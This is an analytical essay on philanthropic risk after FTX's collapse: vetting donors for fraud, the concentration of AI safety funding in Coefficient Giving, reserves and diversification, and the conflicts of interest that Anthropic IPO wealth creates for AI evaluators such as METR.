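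Jonas V, who knew more than most outsiders, was more pessimistic. In November 2021 he put the annual risk that customers would lose funds at 10%, and in March 2022 he lowered it to 5%. He later said he had been reassured over time because crypto prices had crashed without bringing down FTX, Sequoia had invested, and FTX had passed an audit. He was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud, and he lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy.

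His forecasts support both sides. He was worried and had private information, yet he did not predict the fraud and became less worried as the collapse approached. But a 10% risk per year is high for a company that holds the public's money, and he had reasons for his estimate, including reports that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly and propping up the price of its own tokens. He told one person about all his concerns and later found that this person had forgotten most of them.

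Jonas V also explained that he never suspected FTX of mixing customers' money with its own because he didn't know enough about financial regulation to ask. In 2023 he came across an old article about a broker that had mixed its customers' money with that of a related trading firm, and he thought that reading it in 2021 would probably have made him suspect FTX. His account supports hiring professionals, who would have known to ask the question without any inside information.

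### Reasons to keep quiet

Money also affected what people said. MacAskill had pointed out that former critics went on to work with the Future Fund. A commenter called huw replied that staying close to FTX meant staying close to its money, so their cooperation showed little about what they believed. Huw didn't suspect a deliberate cover-up, but thought such pressures mostly work without people noticing. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking against him, especially if they hoped to work at its organisations.

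Huw's objection is convincing for people who took grants or advised the fund. It is much weaker for those who kept their own savings on FTX, because people who suspected theft would not have left their savings there just to stay on good terms with its founder. So some of those who stayed silent probably suspected nothing. A charity vetting a donor can't easily tell whether people are silent because they have no suspicions or because they want to stay on good terms with the donor, which is a reason to ask former colleagues privately.

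### What the investigations covered

Effective Ventures hired an American law firm, Mintz, to examine its relationship with FTX. *EV updates*, a post from December 2023, reported that the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Jason Halperin, the lawyer who led the investigation, added that testimony at the trial was consistent with this finding. The charity did not publish the details, partly to protect the confidentiality of people who had spoken to the lawyers.

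The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) examined whether the trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity had protected its assets and managed conflicts of interest, not whether checks could have exposed FTX. Two trustees also had roles at the FTX Foundation or the Future Fund, and it was sometimes unclear whom they were acting for. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, and it had no dedicated finance team before that year. But the Commission found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over FTX's money and concluded that the trustees acted quickly and diligently after the collapse. The charity returned about $4.2 million.

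Neither result settles whether better checks would have revealed anything. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from Effective Ventures' board partly over its conduct before and after the collapse, called for an outside investigation of the movement's mistakes, with published findings. Such an investigation could establish who received the 2018 warnings and what they did about them. It could also examine a warning from July 2022, when, according to The New Yorker, someone told a chat group of EA leaders that Bankman-Fried's reputation might get "much, much worse". MacAskill has said he doesn't recall seeing the message.

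One opponent of a wider inquiry argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, so there is little to gain from learning how well they spread. No sensible bank, the opponent said, relies on its executives hearing gossip. Someone replied that the movement was still relying on gossip, and that a careful account of how gossip failed might persuade people to build something better. The reply seems right. Such an account would be most useful if it also established whether anyone asked FTX about its board or accounts before agreeing to run its foundation.

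### Our World in Data's refusal

Our World in Data turned down the Future Fund's $7.5 million offer of July 2022. A research organisation called MITRE also declined to finalise a $485,000 grant for work on bioweapon security, according to Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*. Neither organisation would tell Bloomberg why.

These refusals show that a charity could check the Future Fund and turn down a large sum while almost everyone else was accepting. People sometimes also cite them as proof that vetting could have exposed FTX, but trustees might decline a crypto company's money over its reputation, the terms of the grant or a wish to stay independent.

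Bloomberg also found a clue that was visible without any investigation. In May 2022, the health charity 1Day Sooner received a $25,000 Future Fund grant from a company called North Dimension, which later appeared among the bankrupt FTX companies. An unfamiliar name on a bank transfer doesn't prove anything, but it would have been a good reason to ask where the money came from.

### What a warning sign is worth

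Even a fairly good check produces many false alarms when few donors are frauds. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 large donors are fraudulent, and that a check flags half of the fraudulent donors and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Honest | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The check flags 108 people, of whom 10 (about 9%) are fraudulent. A charity that refused everyone flagged would turn away nearly ten honest donors for each fraudulent one, and would still take money from the ten fraudulent donors who passed. Passing the check is only mildly reassuring, since it lowers the chance that a donor is fraudulent from 2% to about 1%.

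The result depends heavily on how common fraud is among donors. If 10% of donors from a poorly regulated industry were frauds, the same check would flag 140 out of 1,000, and 50 of those (36%) would be frauds. This is why a donor's industry matters, even though it isn't evidence about the donor's own conduct.

A flag is still useful because it identifies which donors to investigate further. Suppose the charity asks the original 108 for their accounts and a conversation with their auditor, and this second check catches 80% of the frauds among them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest donors. About 13 people would fail both checks, and eight of them, or roughly 60%, would be frauds, so refusing their donations looks sensible. The calculation assumes that a fraud who passes one check is no more likely than other frauds to pass the next. That is optimistic, since a clean audit can reassure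 both the investors and the charity.

Some precautions, such as accepting a gift without publicly praising the donor, are also easy enough to be worth taking at a 9% risk, and an honest donor loses little by them. Someone who shared Jonas V's estimate of 10% in November 2021 had enough reason to ask for FTX's accounts and keep its name off the fund, though far too little to accuse Bankman-Fried of anything.

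## Depending on one funder and the limits of diversification

A charity can prepare for a donor's failure without being able to predict it. AllAmericanBreakfast, commenting under Kaufman's post, compared such preparation to wearing a seatbelt. Drivers wear one even when they don't expect to crash, because it takes little effort and helps a lot if they do. Effective altruists could likewise have trusted Bankman-Fried completely and still paid for legal advice and contingency plans in case FTX went bankrupt.

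Jason argued that if a leading organisation had commissioned a legal opinion on what happens to grantees when a major donor becomes insolvent, people would easily have guessed which donor it was about. After the collapse, the opinion would have looked like evidence that the organisation had known. Precautions that apply to every donor, such as holding reserves or limiting any one donor's share of the budget, carry less of this risk, and they also protect a charity whose donor is honest.

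### What can go wrong with an honest donor

The most obvious danger is that the money stops, as it did when Open Philanthropy ended its funding for work on the welfare of shrimp, wild animals and insects. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, also lost its Open Philanthropy funding, but it raised more than $1.1 million from other donors in a month. Those donors already knew Lightcone well, and an obscure research group could not count on similar support.

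A dominant funder's preferences can also steer the work, even if the funder never asks for anything. One adviser to large donors recalled strategy meetings in which charities asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. The funder's mistakes then become the whole field's. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that the grantmaker was slow to act on the growing value of technical safety research. The grantmaker was glad that the smaller, independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

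Finally, grantees may hesitate to criticise a funder they can't replace. This is hard to measure because unpublished criticism leaves no trace. But funders do sometimes react to what grantees say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a large AI safety funder, withdrew a grant recommendation over a researcher's public statements, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A funder is entitled to do that, but a grantee with only one funder has much more to fear from such a decision than one with four.

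Reserves help only with the first of these problems, and only for a while. A charity with two years of savings will still want its main donor to renew the grant.

### How much comes from one source

In November 2022, just after FTX collapsed, a charity director estimated that Open Philanthropy and FTX had been expected to supply about 85% of effective altruism's funding. Both depended on the value of two or three volatile assets. For 2023, another writer on the EA Forum put Open Philanthropy's share at 89%. Commenters thought this was too high for some causes, because the estimate left out foundations and government agencies that fund similar work without belonging to the movement.

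The best figures for AI safety come from Manifund, a platform for funding small projects, which collects public numbers and fills the gaps with guesses. Adding up its list gives these totals:

| | Coefficient Giving | All listed funders | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given in 2025 | $409 million | about $566 million | 72% |
| Expected in 2026 | $1 billion | about $1.85 billion | 54% |

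Both percentages are rough. The 2025 total omits at least one sizeable funder, the Astralis Foundation, but also misses some of Coefficient Giving's grants. The $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, so the share for AI alone is probably below 54%. Some money also appears twice, when one funder on the list gives to another.

Concentration does seem to be falling, though not because many new donors have arrived. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that most were giving much more.

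Counting funders also makes the field look more diverse than it is. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, used to be SFF's only funder. In its main 2026 round, Moskovitz supplied about $29 million of the $63 million. SFF's own recommenders assess applications, so this arrangement weakens Coefficient Giving's influence over who gets money, but it would not help much if Moskovitz lost his fortune.

### How long reserves last

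Suppose a research group spends $4 million a year, gets 70% of it from one donor and has $2 million in reserves. If the donor vanishes and the group changes nothing, it is short by $2.8 million a year, and its reserves last about 8.6 months. If the donor's bankruptcy estate also claws back the last quarter's $0.7 million, the reserves last about 5.6 months. A smaller share from the main donor makes a large difference:

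| Main donor's share | Yearly gap | Reserves last | After a clawback of the last quarter's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $2.8 million | 8.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 50% | $2.0 million | 12 months | 9 months |
| 30% | $1.2 million | 20 months | 17 months |

The group could also cut its spending. If it immediately went from $4 million to $3 million, its money would last about 13 months in the 70% case without a clawback. Paying lower salaries from the start would have a similar effect but would shift some risk to the staff, who would be less able to save for a time when grants are scarce.

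These calculations rest on the optimistic assumption that the other donors keep giving. When a major funder collapses, its grantees all look for money at once, and the remaining funders can raise their standards, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX.

Redwood Research, which develops methods for keeping AI systems under control, had a gap of this kind. According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. Its tax filing doesn't explain the fall. A charity may record a grant for several years' work as revenue in a single year, so these figures could exaggerate the drop in funding. Redwood kept going on its savings and still had $6.5 million in assets afterwards. Coefficient Giving has since awarded it more than $70 million over two years, so having savings didn't make Redwood any less dependent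 on one funder.

### Why most groups could not diversify

After FTX collapsed, nearly everyone in effective altruism agreed that charities should have more donors. The EA Forum writer who estimated Open Philanthropy's share at 89% replied that most charities couldn't. If one funder supplies $90 of every $100 in a field, the other $10 can pay half the costs of groups that spend $20 in total. The groups that spend the remaining $80 have to get all of it from the big funder. For every group to get half its money elsewhere without the big funder giving less, other donors would have to give $90, nine times as much. A single charity can diversify, but unless it brings new donors into the field, it takes scarce money from another charity.

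Small donors could not easily fill the gap. One writer guessed that the movement had about 10,000 members and that a tenth of them were earning to give, which might produce $25–50 million a year. Open Philanthropy was giving many times that. Funding would be more evenly split if Moskovitz and Tuna gave less, but nobody would be better off.

This argument was strong for effective altruism as a whole in 2023, but it is much weaker for AI safety now. With Coefficient Giving providing 72% of the funding, other donors would have to give about 2.6 times as much for every group to get half its money from them. On the 2026 estimates, they would need to give only about 1.2 times as much. Some groups won't want money from the OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250 million and owns part of a company they may need to criticise. Without that money, the other donors would need to give about 1.7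 times as much. So the totals no longer rule out a field in which most groups have several large funders.

Some groups already draw on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. Others still depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists a single gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 in *Funders*.

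Charities can also seek money from outside effective altruism, which is especially valuable because the donor might otherwise have spent it on something less useful. But raising it can take years, and a new donor may push the charity towards the donor's own priorities. The match between donor and recipient matters even more for policy groups. Coefficient Giving points out that a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones.

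### Two large funders or one twice as big?

The adviser who described those strategy meetings would rather have two Coefficient Givings than one twice the size. In the adviser's view, a field is too concentrated when no other funder could take over as a grantee's main supporter. A second large funder could support a good project that the first had narrowly rejected. It could also specialise, because a funder that assesses $100 million grants is probably badly suited to assessing $100,000 ones quickly.

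There are good arguments against diversifying. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might hire them away from the old one and end up with the same opinions. Two funders might also pay for the same work without realising it. The most worrying possibility is that harmful projects would find money more easily, since one funder can pay for a dangerous project that nine others have rejected. The adviser's answer was to have a handful of professional funders who compare notes rather than hundreds who act alone.

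That seems about right, although the adviser disclosed running an advisory firm and a fund that would gain from more dispersed giving. A single funder can also back a harmful project, with no other funder of similar size to argue against it. A few funders would provide most of the benefit of second opinions without giving bad ideas many more chances to find a backer.

Coefficient Giving has itself been asking other donors to fund AI safety. Many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, to give roughly one more. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. It estimates that the gifts it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety.

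Matching gives other donors a good reason to join, but a group that receives half its budget from Good Ventures through matching still loses that half if Good Ventures leaves. Coefficient Giving also decides whom to match, so its judgement still has a large influence on which groups get funded.

### The new AI fortunes

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many of its 5,300 employees have also become rich, and the company matches their gifts of shares.

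Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic and will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use, and AI safety research will continue inside Anthropic. It is therefore unclear how much of this fund, or of the founders' money, will reach independent safety groups.

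The money also won't arrive all at once, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work helped inspire effective altruism, told Pollard that the windfall was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, was more cautious, saying that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder and that he expected midsize donors to play an outsize role.

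Hundreds of new donors would make it much less likely that one person's change of mind could close a charity, but they would protect it less against a fall in Anthropic's share price. If a charity's donors are ten Anthropic employees, they can each decide separately whether to give, but until they sell, their wealth is in the same company's shares. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and had slipped closer to $1 trillion nine days later. The founders' pledge would be worth about $131 billion at the first figure and $75 billion at the second.

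Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, so the field's largest existing donors and its likely new ones have some of their wealth in the same company. A spokesperson said the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the nonprofit.

The comparison with FTX is limited because Anthropic's shares trade publicly, so anyone can see what they are worth, and donors can sell them once the restrictions end. A charity can reduce its own risk by selling donated shares promptly and not relying on pledges to hire staff. The remaining risk is that the price falls before the donors sell.

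### From fraud to conflicts of interest

A charity worried about fraud would run the usual checks on the donor's industry, company and character. These checks are fairly easy for a gift from an Anthropic employee, but they miss the main problem. If the charity assesses AI companies, even an honest donor who earned their shares honestly has a financial interest in its findings.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes an EA Forum essay which argued that Anthropic wealth could distort the field without anyone intending it. Donors who work at an AI company will naturally support groups whose work is compatible with the company's continued growth, so groups that want to stop or tightly restrict the company will get less, even if nobody threatens them. The essay's author accepted the objection that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another and that some may well fund the company's critics, and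 proposed a rough test. The worry would look justified if, within five years, Anthropic wealth supplied more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits while groups that recommend binding limits on AI grew more slowly than the rest.

Critics of the field think funding ties have already compromised the independence of AI safety groups. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) used funding links to question the independence of groups that warn about AI. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic writing on X, went further and described METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, as being on Anthropic's payroll. He argued that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success because Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and dominates the funding of AI safety groups.

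The payroll claim is wrong. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and the supporters it names include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. A weaker version of Bass's point still holds, because METR's list is incomplete and includes gifts that SFF recommended, some of which Moskovitz may now be funding.

METR has also tightened its rules as the conflict has grown. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes described an earlier policy under which METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now says it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This rules out some possible donors while METR competes for researchers with companies that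 pay extremely well, and Barnes said fundraising limited its hiring.

Refusing the money doesn't make METR fully independent either. METR discloses that it uses large amounts of free computing access from the companies it studies. These companies have no legal obligation to let it test their unreleased models, so they could in principle withdraw access after a harsh report, however carefully METR chooses its donors.

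Astralis, which funds METR, applies a similar rule to the money it accepts. It takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It still expected to raise about $100 million in 2026, according to Manifund, so a funder can refuse AI company money and grow quickly.

Others think such rules give up too much. An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company wrote that owning them didn't affect their decisions much, and that the good the money could do was worth the conflict of interest. The employee may be right about their own decisions, but outsiders can't check.

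Some evidence suggests that grantees can criticise companies in which their donors have a stake. SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety, gets most of its money from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, although Anthropic still ranks first. Prominent safety researchers have also publicly disagreed with the company. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." But most Anthropic employees haven't been able to give much of their stock yet, so it is too early to tell how freely people will speak when more of their salaries depend on those donations.

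A total ban on AI company money seems unnecessary for groups that don't assess or regulate the companies. If Anthropic's staff paid for malaria nets and introductory courses, donors without AI shares could move their own money to evaluators such as METR. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures do something similar with their own investments. By default, they now donate their equity in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they back to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund. That charity doesn't judge AI companies, but it takes on the risk that the shares will fall.
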